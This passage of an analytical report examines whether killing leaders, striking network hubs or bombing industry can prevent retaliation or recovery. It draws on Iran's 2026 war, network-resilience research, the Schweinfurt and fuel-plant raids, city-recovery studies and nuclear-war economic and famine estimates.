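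Iran's coordination did suffer. It launched at least 20 barrages at Israel on February 28, but only four in the next 24 hours. The Institute for the Study of War thought units might be struggling to organize large attacks, and cited reports that some commanders had stopped going to their bases for fear of strikes. It also thought the loss of launchers and storage sites had reduced Iran's fire. On March 9 it again emphasized the loss of missiles and drones.

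Giustozzi offers a different explanation. His sources said the original plan was a massive attack on Israel, but the Guards changed it twice within days, deciding to ration their missiles and spread the war to the Gulf states to raise oil prices. If so, somebody was still planning for the whole force. Jewish Insider's *Iran’s missile capabilities degraded despite recent increase in missile attacks, experts say* (2026) cites an analyst who found that Iran was timing its attacks overnight, with fewer missiles in each. That also suggests some coordination, though crews could have followed a simple timing rule without talking to one another.

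In the war of June 2025, Israel killed many senior Iranian commanders in the first 48 hours. This delayed Iran's reply, but Iran still fired on the first night. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) notes that Iran's salvos became less coordinated over the following days, while in 2026 it kept up attacks on many more countries. The article attributes much of the difference to decentralized command. It adds that launcher losses may explain part of the 2025 decline, and that the American military build-up gave Iran more warning in 2026. Because the two wars differed in so many ways, we cannot tell from comparing them how much the doctrine itself achieved.

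### Attacks that Tehran disowned

Some of the strikes embarrassed Iran's own government. Araghchi said a drone attack on Oman was "not our choice". RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* reports that Turkey intercepted an Iranian missile on March 4 and that Azerbaijan accused Iran a day later of firing drones at an airport. Iran's military chief denied both.

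On March 7 Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian apologized to neighboring countries for strikes on them, saying the armed forces had lost their commanders and "acted on their own authority" (quoted in The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash*). Missiles and drones were flying toward Gulf states as he spoke, according to the Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026). Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) warned that decapitation might leave nobody able to recall forces acting on delegated authority.

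The evidence that Iranian units acted without orders is mixed. A government that wants to hurt its neighbors without taking the blame has good reason to say that its soldiers acted alone, and Giustozzi's sources described the Gulf attacks as deliberate. The Guards had answered only to Khamenei (Fortune, 2026), so someone else may have been able to stop them even though the president could not. Iran later entered a ceasefire, which would have been difficult if nobody had controlled its missile crews.

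### Who governed Iran by late 2026

A council of three carried out the supreme leader's duties until March 8, when the clerics of the Assembly of Experts chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. Mojtaba had not appeared in public by late November, though he issued a written message on November 26, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026). Iranian officials said he was alive and in charge, but the president had spoken of difficulty communicating with him.

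In practice, six men from the Supreme National Security Council made the main decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*. They included the president, the foreign minister and Ahmad Vahidi, commander of the Guards. Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* explains that the council's decisions formally take effect only once the supreme leader confirms them. Vahidi had effectively led the Guards since the war began but was officially appointed only in August, when Iran filled six top military and security posts within 48 hours, according to Vatanka's *Iran’s New War Cabinet Is Really an Old One* (2026).

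The new leaders were more willing to escalate in some ways. The elder Khamenei had never closed the Strait of Hormuz, and his successors kept it closed for months. They were also more flexible in some negotiations, and in November they offered to let nuclear inspectors return. They kept the devolved chain of command so that missile launches would continue if another attack killed them too.

### When killing leaders works

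Most research on targeting leaders concerns insurgent and terrorist groups, so it is an imperfect guide to states. Jenna Jordan examined 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 and found that losing a leader generally did not make a group more likely to collapse. Older, larger and religious groups were especially resilient. She later emphasized bureaucracy and popular support as sources of resilience, because a group with clear rules and local backing can replace the people it loses.

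Patrick Johnston suspected that such comparisons were misleading, because governments often target leaders in the hardest wars. He instead compared successful attempts with failed ones, since luck often decided which succeeded. In 118 attempts against insurgent leaders, he found that success made a government more likely to win and reduced violence. Bryan Price studied 207 terrorist groups and also found that decapitation shortened their lives, but the effect weakened as groups aged and disappeared after about 20 years. The Islamic Republic was 47 years old in 2026 and had a large bureaucracy, so all three would probably have expected it to survive.

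Removing a leader has clearly worked in some cases. Peru's capture of Abimael Guzmán in 1992 crippled the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency that depended heavily on him. *Why Decapitation Doesn’t Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (2026) reports that Delcy Rodríguez, who replaced Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela after his removal, has put up only token resistance to American demands. It argues that removing a leader brings concessions only if the successor sees the consequences of resistance differently from the old leader. Venezuela's state did not collapse, and its armed forces obeyed the new leader.

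Israel's attack on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, in September 2024 probably came closest to preventing retaliation. Israel blew up thousands of the group's pagers and radios, then killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and much of its command within two weeks, while bombing its rocket stores. Analysts had expected Hezbollah to fire thousands of rockets a day in a full war. It fired far fewer, though still hundreds on some days, until the ceasefire in November. Because Israel attacked the leaders, communications and rockets together, nobody can say how much each attack contributed.

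Replacing a whole government has a worse record. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Alexander Downes studied about 120 cases of foreign-imposed regime change since 1816 and found that such changes made civil war more likely. One reason is that the defeated army may break up and its soldiers take their weapons home. An attacker who destroys the chain of command may then face many armed groups, with nobody able to surrender for them.

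### A coordinated reply and a scattered one

Crews can get many more missiles past a defense if they coordinate their launches. Suppose a defense can engage 20 missiles at a time and stops 90 percent of those it engages. If 100 missiles arrive together, 82 get through, because the defense engages only 20 and stops 18 of them. If isolated crews fire the same 100 missiles in ten separate groups of ten, the defense can engage every missile, and only about ten get through. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that Iran's scattered units are harder to finish off but do less damage because they do not reach "critical mass".

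Cutting the number of hits from 82 to ten may decide a conventional war, but ten nuclear hits would still be ruinous. A nuclear attacker therefore has to stop every crew that can fire on its own, as well as the leaders who would coordinate them.

Decapitation is most likely to prevent all retaliation when weapons cannot fire without a code and everyone who has the code is dead or out of contact. Mohan notes that India keeps nuclear authority centralized under its prime minister, which guards against accidental use but raises this danger.

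Even delaying retaliation can give an attacker time to hunt for surviving forces, as Winter-Levy warned about cyberattacks. SETA's *Explosions heard in Tehran as new Israeli airstrikes hit Iranian capital* estimates that killing some of Iran's leaders could slow its response for 24 to 72 hours, though it might also provoke a wider one. A few days' delay would do little against a submarine that carries written instructions for its commander and enough food for another two months.

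## Do infrastructure networks collapse when their most connected points are hit?

Leaders who survive an attack need a network to send orders. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, tried to design one that would keep working after a nuclear attack. Later researchers asked whether an attacker could break up the internet, a power grid or any other large network by destroying a few well-connected points. Warden's theory of paralysis and the EMP Commission's warnings about electricity both depend partly on the answer.

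### Baran's mesh

In a centralized network, every station has a line to one central station, so a single hit on the center disconnects all the others. Joining several of these star-shaped networks removes the single weak point but leaves a few very important stations. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, instead proposed a mesh in which each station links to several neighbors and none matters much more than the rest.

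Baran simulated attacks on an 18-by-18 grid of 324 stations. He counted a station as a survivor only if it was intact and could reach the largest group of stations still connected to each other. He excluded the smaller groups because he wanted to know how many stations could still work together. He described each network by its redundancy level, the ratio of its links to the minimum needed to join all the stations. At level three, each station has about six links, since every link has two ends.

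A network at level three could take an extremely heavy attack and lose hardly any stations beyond those the weapons destroyed. Adding more links gave little further protection. But each network held together only up to a certain intensity of attack, and then fell apart quickly.

Baran also calculated how many weapons an attacker would need to cut a network in two along a line crossed by 32 links. If each weapon has a 50 percent chance of destroying its link, the attacker needs 288, or nine per link, for a better than 90 percent chance of cutting them all. Even if the attack succeeded, the largest surviving group might contain almost half the original stations. The attack would fail if the attacker had overlooked a link or overestimated the weapons.

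Spare links help only if the network can route messages over them. Engineers often chose a few separate routes in advance for each pair of stations, and Baran found that this worked much less well after an attack. Suppose there are three such routes, each passing through ten other stations, and an attack destroys 20 percent of all stations. Each route has an 11 percent chance of surviving, so there is a 29 percent chance that at least one survives. A mesh contains far more than three routes, but nobody knows before the attack which ones will be left. Baran therefore wanted each station to pass short, standard blocks of data along the best route still open, with no central control for an enemy to destroy. The internet now routes data in much the same way.

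Baran's *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962) noted that the benefit of extra equipment grows exponentially only if each added piece fails independently. In a mesh, software that every station runs could make them all fail together.

### Networks with hubs

Baran's mesh had no hubs, meaning points with far more connections than most, but many real networks seem to have them. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared simulated networks of both kinds. Each had 10,000 points, or nodes, and 20,000 links, an average of four links per node. In one network, the nodes were linked at random, so most had a similar number of links. The other grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, so a few became hubs.

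Albert and colleagues then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected. They measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes and the share of nodes in the largest connected cluster.

In the hub network, randomly removing 5 percent of the nodes did not lengthen the paths, because most nodes had few links and hardly any paths ran through them. Removing the most connected 5 percent doubled the average path length, and the network broke into small pieces after losing about 18 percent of its nodes this way. In the network without hubs, removing the most connected nodes had nearly the same effect as removing nodes at random.

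Real networks gave more extreme results. On a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, losing 2.5 percent at random had no effect on path lengths, although routers normally fail at only about an eighth of that rate. Losing the most connected 2.5 percent more than tripled the average path length, and the map broke apart once Albert and colleagues had removed about 3 percent, or fewer than 200 nodes. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke apart after losing its most connected 6.7 percent. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of this research, describes a similar pattern in food webs, which fragment after losing about 95 percent of their species at random but only about 20 percent if the best-connected species go first.

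These simulated attackers knew the whole network. *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* found that an attack became drastically less effective if it missed just the largest hub, which had 1,458 links in the paper's internet model of 6,470 nodes. A network that depends heavily on hubs can therefore gain a lot from concealment.

### How much random loss a network can take

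Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, found a formula for the share of nodes that a network can lose at random before it falls apart. Let *k*₁ be the average number of links per node and *k*₂ the average of the square of that number. The threshold is

*f* = 1 − 1/(*k*₂/*k*₁ − 1).

The formula can be derived by considering the node at the end of a link. A cluster can stretch across a large network only if that node has, on average, at least one more link leading onward. Nodes with many links are more likely to be at the end of a link, so the average number of links at a node reached this way is *k*₂/*k*₁, and the number leading onward is one less. Randomly removing a fraction *f* of the nodes cuts the onward links by the same fraction. The network breaks up when (1 − *f*)(*k*₂/*k*₁ − 1) falls to one, and solving for *f* gives the formula.

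The review *Network resilience* (2020) shows that a simple random network breaks up after losing a fraction 1 − 1/*k*₁ of its nodes at random, where *k*₁ is the average number of links per node. With an average of four links, the network can lose 75 percent of its nodes. Albert and colleagues instead reported that their network without hubs broke up after losing about 28 percent. The formula agrees with an older exact result for random networks, so the 28 percent figure is probably wrong for random loss.

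If 1 percent of the nodes are hubs with 202 links each and the rest have only two, the average is still four links, but *k*₂ rises from 20 to 412 and the threshold rises to 99 percent. Cohen and colleagues found that the threshold for an internet-like network is also over 99 percent.

A network can pass this test and still provide little service. If a country loses 90 percent of its telephone exchanges, customers of the surviving 10 percent may be able to call one another, but everyone else has no telephone service. The formula assumes that links join nodes at random, regardless of distance. In a large square grid where each node links only to its four nearest neighbors, losing about 41 percent of the nodes at random is enough to break up the network.

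### Why removing hubs needs a different calculation

The formula for random loss assumes that losing 1 percent of the nodes removes about 1 percent of the links. Hubs have far more than their share of links, so removing them also removes many links from the nodes that survive. In *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, Cohen, Erez and colleagues therefore recalculated the averages for a network without its hubs, then treated the broken links as a random loss among the remaining nodes.

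In the example above, the hubs are 1 percent of the nodes but hold just over half of all link ends. Each ordinary node has two links, so someone arriving along one has exactly one other link to leave by. Removing the hubs cuts that to about half a link on average, and the network breaks into small pieces, even though it could survive the random loss of 99 percent of its nodes.

A little more redundancy among the ordinary nodes changes this result. If they have three links each and the hubs have 103, the average is still four, but the hubs hold only 26 percent of the link ends. After the hubs are removed, an ordinary node still has about 1.5 onward links on average, so the network holds together.

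| Network, with an average of four links per node | Random loss needed to break it up | After losing the most connected 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Random, without hubs | 75% | Holds together |
| Hubs with 202 links, other nodes with 2 | 99% | Breaks up |
| Hubs with 103 links, other nodes with 3 | 96% | Holds together |

According to Cohen and colleagues' equations, a network with the distribution of links that the internet was thought to have breaks apart once about 5.6 percent of its nodes are removed, starting with the best connected. Removing those nodes destroys about 38 percent of the connections. *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"* argues that this method seriously overestimates resilience because it treats the number of links per node as continuous, when it is always a whole number. The true threshold may therefore be even lower.

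Service can also suffer before the network breaks up. In a well-connected network of 10,000 nodes with four links each, a message takes about seven steps to reach a typical destination. Near the breaking point, the number of steps grows with the square root of the number of nodes in the cluster, and the square root of 10,000 is 100.

### Where the internet's hubs are

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, objected that the internet's physical core does not have these hubs. They examined Abilene, an American academic network that published exact details of its equipment. Its core was a sparse mesh of routers (the machines that direct traffic) joined by fast, long-distance connections, and each core router had only a few links. Routers with many links were only near the edge, where they served local users. They also checked regional and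 commercial networks and reached the same conclusion.

Engineering limits explain this pattern. A router can process only so much data per second, so it can have a few fast links or many slow ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so engineers combine traffic from many users before sending it across the country.

Doyle and colleagues built model networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links but were wired differently. One had its best-connected routers at the center, while another, modeled on Abilene, had them at the edge. The Abilene-like network could carry about 118 times as much traffic, and losing its best-connected routers cut off only their own low-speed users. Even after substantial damage, it carried more traffic than the hub-centered network did intact. The number of links at each node is therefore not enough to show whether a network depends on its hubs.

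The disagreement is partly about what counts as a node. Albert and colleagues used a map in which each node was a whole network, such as an internet provider's. One provider may have equipment in many cities, so a bomb cannot remove its network the way a simulation can. Doyle and colleagues studied individual routers, which a bomb can destroy. Their work is more relevant to a physical attack, while a software fault that disabled a provider's entire network would be closer to what Albert and colleagues simulated.

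Doyle and colleagues thought the internet's real weakness was in its protocols, the rules that all its machines follow. The internet copes well with equipment that stops working, because routers detect the failure and redirect traffic, but it copes badly with equipment that stays on and misbehaves, such as computers infected by a worm. The 2010 fault at the Wyoming missile base seems to have been a small example of this second problem, since the control centers' own routine messages jammed the system.

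### Designing for the expected shock

A system designed to withstand expected damage can still be weak against other kinds. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, showed this with a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire spreads to every tree connected to it. The designer wants as many trees as possible to remain after the fire.

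A forest planted at random does worse above a certain density, because most of the trees join into one large cluster. A designer who knows where sparks usually land can plant far more densely and leave lines of empty squares as firebreaks around the dangerous areas. In the simulations, this kept more than 90 percent of the grid covered with unburned trees. But areas where sparks were rare had few firebreaks, so a spark there started a much larger fire. Planting a single tree in a firebreak could also let a fire through.

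Suppose a forest has 1,000 trees and 99 percent of sparks land in its northern half. A designer divides the north into ten blocks of 50 trees and leaves the south as one block of 500. The average fire then burns about 55 trees, compared with about 91 if the whole forest were divided into 11 equal blocks. If the sparks later start landing evenly across the forest, the average loss rises to 275, but with equal blocks it would still be about 91. An arsonist who has seen the plan will start a fire in the south and burn 500 trees.

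Carlson and Doyle gave the electric grid as one example. Its many connections and automatic switches let it absorb most disturbances, but a small fault can occasionally grow into a failure costing billions of dollars. They did not claim that the forest was a realistic model of any particular system.

Such fragility can be avoided. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, the designer can choose to avoid total ruin instead of seeking the best average result, which made very large fires much rarer in the same forest model. A country preparing for an enemy has good reason to design this way, since an enemy can deliberately cause an event that would otherwise be rare. The design does somewhat worse in ordinary years, which a private company may be reluctant to accept.

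### When networks depend on each other

Power stations need computers and communication lines to control them, and these need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modeled how failures could pass back and forth between two networks that depend on each other. They paired each node in one network with a node in the other and assumed that neither could work without its partner. A node also failed if it lost its connection to the largest cluster in its own network.

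Suppose an accident destroys some power stations. The computers that relied on them stop, which cuts other computers off from the main communication network. Those computers stop too, and the power stations they controlled shut down. This continues until no more stations or computers fail or nothing useful remains. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later paper with almost the same title, illustrates how one failed power station could black out more than half the system.

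The linked networks are much weaker than either would be alone. A single random network needs an average of just over one link per node to hold together, but when two networks depend on each other, each needs an average of about 2.45. With four links per node, a single network can lose 75 percent of its nodes at random before it breaks up, while the linked pair can lose only about 39 percent.

| Random loss, with four links per node | Still working in a single network | Still working in the linked pair |
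|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | None |

These figures come from applying Buldyrev and colleagues' equations to very large networks. After a 40 percent loss, the working share of the linked pair falls from 60 percent to 53, 43, 39 and 36 percent in successive rounds, and keeps falling until no large cluster is left. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast, with isolated networks failing gradually and interdependent ones abruptly. At the threshold, one more hit could do far more damage than all the hits just before it.

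When two networks depend on each other, hubs stop being an advantage against random failures, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. For the same average number of links, a network with more hubs also has more nodes with few links, which are easy to cut off.

But dependence in the model is stricter than it usually is in practice. Many telephone exchanges have batteries, and some power stations can run for a while under manual control. When radar interference off San Diego disabled remote valve controls in 1999, technicians could still turn the valves by hand. Such backups slow the cascade and may stop it. They protect much less against the kind of outage the EMP Commission feared, one that outlasts the batteries.

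### Why a map of connections misleads about electricity

Physical laws determine how electricity divides among all available paths, whereas a message can be sent along one chosen route. If a substation fails, the power it carried may shift to lines far away, and an undamaged substation nearby may take on none of it.

Losing one power line can cause a cascade even when plenty of connections remain. Suppose three lines can each carry 100 units of power and are each carrying 80. If one fails, the other two must carry 120 each, so their safety switches disconnect them and all 240 units are lost, even though a map would have shown two intact routes after the first failure. If operators quickly cut demand to 200 units, the two lines can keep running, and only about 17 percent of demand goes unmet.

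Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how misleading a map of a power grid's connections could be. They simulated random failures and deliberate attacks using data on 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and a standard test network. For each case, they compared the size of the blackout in a power-flow model with two measures based only on the grid's connections.

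By all three measures, deliberate attacks did more harm than random failures, so the general lesson about important points still held. But the worst kind of attack depended on the measure used, and the measures often gave very different results for the same event. The correlation between lost connections and blackout size was only 0.48, so lost connections explained about 23 percent of the variation in blackout size. Many events that cut fewer than 10 percent of the connections to generators caused very large blackouts. Earlier researchers had applied connection models to similar data on the American grid and reached opposite conclusions about which points mattered most.

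Hines and colleagues' model also simplifies how current flows and how operators respond, and it uses overloaded lines as a stand-in for several other kinds of failure. Still, it includes physics that a plain map leaves out. Relying on a map might lead an attacker to waste weapons on points that hardly matter, or a defender to leave the grid exposed to a very small fault.

### Blackouts and broken equipment

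Large blackouts have happened without any attack. On August 14, 2003, power lines sagging into trees helped cause one that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Most had power again within about two days. Safety switches had disconnected most of the equipment before it could burn out, so operators could gradually turn it back on.

A single blow has to work before people can stop it, and a cascade like this can be that fast, but much of the grid's capacity remains afterwards. An attacker who wants a long outage also has to destroy equipment that is slow to replace. Suppose power companies have ten spares of some essential component and can get two new ones a month. They can replace ten losses from stock, but after 50 losses they will wait 20 months for the last replacement. Spares, shared designs and factories that can increase production can therefore matter as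 much after an attack as the number of connections did before it.

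## How bombed industries and populations recover

In 1943 American planners thought the loss of one product, ball bearings, would cripple the German war economy. Tanks, aircraft and most other machines need them, and about half of Germany's came from factories around the town of Schweinfurt.

### The ball-bearing raids

Two hundred B-17 bombers attacked Schweinfurt on August 17, and in September its factories produced only 35 percent as many bearings as before the raid. A second raid on October 14 badly damaged the factories again. But the Americans lost 36 bombers in the first raid and 62 of 228 in the second, and they did not return for four months.

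The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) found no evidence that the attacks on Germany's ball-bearing industry had any measurable effect on essential war production. Germany had large stocks of bearings and redesigned equipment to use other types. The government gave one official unlimited priority for workers and materials and dispersed production. The bombs also damaged buildings much more than the machines inside. By autumn 1944, bearing production was back to its pre-raid level.

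The size of the loss helps explain this. If Schweinfurt made half of Germany's bearings and its output fell to 35 percent of normal while other plants kept working, national production fell to about 68 percent. A three-month stock would then have covered the shortfall for about nine months. If every plant had fallen to 35 percent, the same stock would have lasted less than five months.

Some German factories ran very short of bearings and sent motorcycle couriers to Schweinfurt to fetch them by the case. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later wrote that repeated, simultaneous attacks on all the bearing plants would have stopped arms production within about four months. Nobody can test that claim, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

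Aircraft factories recovered even faster. In early 1944 Allied bombers hit every known aircraft plant in Germany, yet the Luftwaffe accepted more planes in March than in January. It reportedly accepted 39,807 that year, up from 15,596 in 1942. A special staff split production into small units and put idle machines to work. Much of German industry ran only one shift a day, so it had more room to recover than an economy working at full capacity.

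### What dispersal costs

Germany lost some output when it dispersed its aircraft plants. Monthly acceptances of its standard fighter, the Me 109, fell from 725 in July 1943 to 357 in December. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey attributed part of the fall to the dispersal and part to bad weather, which delayed test flights.

The Soviet Union lost much more output in 1941, when it moved factories out of the German army's path. It loaded machinery from more than 1,500 enterprises onto trains and sent it to the Urals, Siberia and other regions far from the front. By Soviet figures, industrial output fell by more than half between June and November, partly because Germany had captured many mines and factories. Monthly production of combat aircraft fell from about 2,300 in September to about 630 in November. But in 1942 the Soviet Union built about 25,000 aircraft, far more than Germany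 did.

The Soviet Union had months to move its factories and a large safe region to put them in. A country expecting a single blow would have to disperse its factories beforehand, and pay for the extra transport and duplicate equipment even if no attack came.

The United States tried a mild form of dispersal in 1951, when President Truman announced a policy of encouraging companies, partly through tax breaks, to build new defense plants at least 10 miles or so from crowded industrial areas. Because the policy relied mostly on persuasion and left existing factories where they were, it probably reduced output only slightly, but it also did little to protect those factories.

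Bombs soon became too powerful for a 10-mile gap to be enough protection. The 15-megaton bomb that the United States tested in 1954 could do roughly as much blast damage at 10 miles as the Hiroshima bomb did at one mile.

### Fuel and railways in 1944

Allied bombers eventually crippled the German economy by attacking fuel and transport. Germany's aviation gasoline came almost entirely from 13 synthetic fuel plants, which were too large and complex to split up easily. The same plants also supplied much of the nitrogen and methanol for explosives. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reported that both output and traffic fell.

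| | Before the main attacks | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic aviation gasoline per month | 175,000 tons (April 1944) | 5,000 tons (September 1944) |
| Synthetic nitrogen per month | 75,000 tons (early 1944) | 20,000 tons (end of 1944) |
| Railway freight cars loaded per week | 900,000 (August 1944) | 214,000 (early March 1945) |
| Ruhr coal cars loaded per day | 21,400 (start of 1944) | 9,000 (January 1945) |

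Germany used as many as 350,000 people to repair and disperse its fuel industry. After the first attack on Leuna, the largest plant, several thousand workers had it partly running again in about ten days. But bombers had to attack Leuna 22 times over a year, dropping 18,328 tons of bombs, to hold its average output to 9 percent of capacity.

Repeated attacks reduce the output of a plant like this far more than a single attack does. Suppose each attack stops production for 10 days, after which output climbs steadily to normal over the next 50. The plant loses the equivalent of 35 days' production to a single attack, or about 10 percent of a year's output. An attack every 30 days holds average output to about 13 percent of normal.

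Some industries could be crippled with fewer attacks. Three factories made most of Germany's trucks, and one of them, Opel's at Brandenburg, never recovered after a single raid in August 1944.

The investigators considered the attack on transport decisive because almost every industry needed coal. But the effect took time to reach the front. German production of tanks and other armored vehicles peaked in December 1944, three months after the heavy attacks on the railways began.

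The Allies never systematically attacked Germany's power stations, partly because they believed that the grid could switch electricity from one region to another. Investigators concluded that this belief was wrong, because Germany was already short of power and destroying its 45 largest stations would have removed almost 40 percent of its capacity. The Allies had therefore wasted bombs on an industry that could recover, when power generation might not have recovered.

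### Ukraine and Iran

Ukraine has relied heavily on dispersal since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Hundreds of companies make drones, many in small workshops that can move if Russia finds them. Ukrainian officials said the country made more than two million drones in 2024, despite regular missile attacks. Drones suit this approach because workers can assemble them with simple tools, whereas explosives and rocket fuel need larger plants. Ukraine also buys many components from China, receives money from its allies and has arranged to make some weapons abroad.

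Iran has been rebuilding under less favorable conditions. Its crews repaired one bombed bridge within days, according to an Israeli official cited in The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026). By July, satellite images showed new buildings at Raja Shimi Industries, a plant near Tehran that analysts believe makes missile components. Jim Lamson, the former CIA analyst, thought factories making more complex components might need months to recover, but that Iran might meanwhile be able to assemble hundreds of missiles and drones from underground stocks.

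Western officials said in October that Iran had preserved parts of its arms industry, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes*. One official also said Russia was supplying missiles. The White House rejected the assessment and said the United States had destroyed Iran's missile factories.

In November, The Jerusalem Post relayed a figure of about 50 ballistic missiles a month for Iranian production. At that rate, Iran would need about 44 months to replace the more than 2,200 it had reportedly fired. It may be able to sustain that rate only until its stored components run out. Lamson thought the strikes had probably done serious long-term damage to the factories.

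### How cities recover

Economists have used wartime bombing to test whether a city hit by a sudden disaster eventually returns to its old size. In 2002, Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* compared 303 Japanese cities. American bombers had burned some of them almost completely and barely touched others.

"Bones, Bombs, and Break Points," a study of Japanese cities, used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to estimate how much bombing had changed each city's population between 1940 and 1947, then tested whether the cities with the largest losses grew faster afterwards. After allowing for growth before the war, a typical bombed city had regained about three-quarters of its lost share of the population by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Government spending on reconstruction explained very little of this recovery. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55 to 96 percent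 between 1947 and 1960, and reconstruction spending added less than one percentage point to that growth.

Many residents of Japan's bombed cities fled and later returned. More than ten million people, one-seventh of the population of the home islands, left the cities during the last 18 months of the war. Hiroshima also returned to its earlier growth trend, though more slowly than most cities. Returning residents cannot fully explain its recovery, because the bomb immediately killed at least a fifth of the population.

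In a later study of 114 cities and eight industries, Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically recovered even the particular industries they had before the war. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* found a similar pattern within Hiroshima, where the bomb destroyed the center and spared the outskirts. Within five years, people and businesses had returned to roughly their old distribution across the city.

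Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm used a similar method in 2004 to compare wartime destruction in German cities with later population growth. They found that West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones had, but East German cities did not. The bombing alone cannot explain the difference. East Germany also had a planned economy, paid heavy reparations to the Soviet Union and lost millions of people to the West.

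In a 2011 study of 584 Vietnamese districts, Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland found no lasting harm from American bombing in poverty rates, consumption, literacy, electricity supply or population density by about 2002. The United States might have bombed poorer districts more heavily, so they used each district's distance from the old border between North and South Vietnam, where bombing was heaviest, to separate the effect of bombing from earlier differences.

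### The undamaged hinterland

These studies compare places within one country, so they cannot measure how much bombing harmed the whole country. If bombs had halved the population of every Japanese city and no city had recovered, each would still have had the same share of the urban population as before. Miguel and Roland acknowledged this limit in their own work.

Japan, West Germany and Vietnam could also draw on undamaged places. American bombers had spared most Japanese towns and villages, which could take in refugees and later supply workers. About 6.6 million Japanese soldiers and civilians returned from overseas, accounting for about 45 percent of the country's population growth between 1945 and 1950. Japan and West Germany received American aid, and Vietnam received Soviet aid. Hiroshima recovered in a country that could send it people, food and building materials, so its recovery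 is weak evidence of how a country would recover after losing most of its cities at once.

### The race to restore production

In 1979 *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), considered what would happen if much of that help disappeared. It began with attacks much smaller than an all-out war. OTA calculated that ten Soviet missiles, each carrying ten warheads, could destroy 64 percent of American oil-refining capacity and kill about 5 million people. The missiles could do this in under an hour, whereas Allied bombers took months to do comparable damage to Germany's fuel supply. OTA still thought the economy could recover, though only after immense disruption.

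Government estimates were that an attack on a wide range of military and economic targets would immediately kill 35 to 77 percent of the population in the United States and 20 to 40 percent in the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought some people would probably survive, and that even a few million could run a reasonably modern economy in favorable conditions. With far fewer people to supply, there would at first be enough of most goods except medicines.

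OTA thought the survivors would then have to restore production before their stocks ran out. If production fell short of consumption and wear on machinery, they would have less to work with each year, and production might fall further. OTA thought this spiral might leave the United States with "the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages."

The race has a simple mathematical form. Let *g* be the gap between yearly use, including worn-out machinery, and yearly production just after the attack. If production rises steadily by *r* each year while use stays the same, the gap closes after *g*/*r* years, and the survivors need a stock of at least

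*g*² / (2*r*).

Suppose they use 100 units a year and can at first produce only 40.

| Conditions | Starting gap | Yearly rise in production | Stock needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast repair | 60 | 20 | 11 months' use |
| Slow repair | 60 | 10 | 22 months' use |
| Fast repair, with 30 units of imports a year | 30 | 20 | 3 months' use |

Imports that cover half the gap reduce the necessary stock by three-quarters, so an undamaged outside world matters a great deal. However, OTA warned that other countries could also endanger the survivors.

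The formula treats all goods as interchangeable, but a missing part can stop a factory that has everything else. OTA could not reliably estimate such bottlenecks, because economic models could not predict how well people would find substitutes. It expected the worst problems to be organizational. Workers might not leave home if looters threatened it, money might lose its value, and people might hide supplies for fear that the government would seize them. In the Soviet Union, hardened machine tools might survive but be buried under rubble or left in places too radioactive to enter (Atomic Archive copy of the study).

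### Food after a nuclear war

A large nuclear war might also ruin harvests in countries that were not attacked. Burning cities produce soot, and if enough of it rises above the rain clouds, it can block sunlight around the world for years. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (2022), Xia, Robock and colleagues modeled six wars that would send 5 million to 150 million metric tons of soot into the upper atmosphere.

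Xia and colleagues used climate models to estimate how soot from a nuclear war would change sunlight, temperature and rainfall, then calculated the effects on major crops and fish catches. With more than 5 million tons of soot, almost every country would face serious food shortages that livestock and fishing could not make up. The researchers estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Their main calculations assumed that international food trade would stop.

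The amount of soot is the most disputed part of this work. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of extinction risks, notes that Reisner and colleagues predicted less soot and less severe effects. Reisner's team at Los Alamos had modeled a war between India and Pakistan. Alan Robock (one of Xia's coauthors) and others replied that the team had simulated fires in an area with too little to burn.

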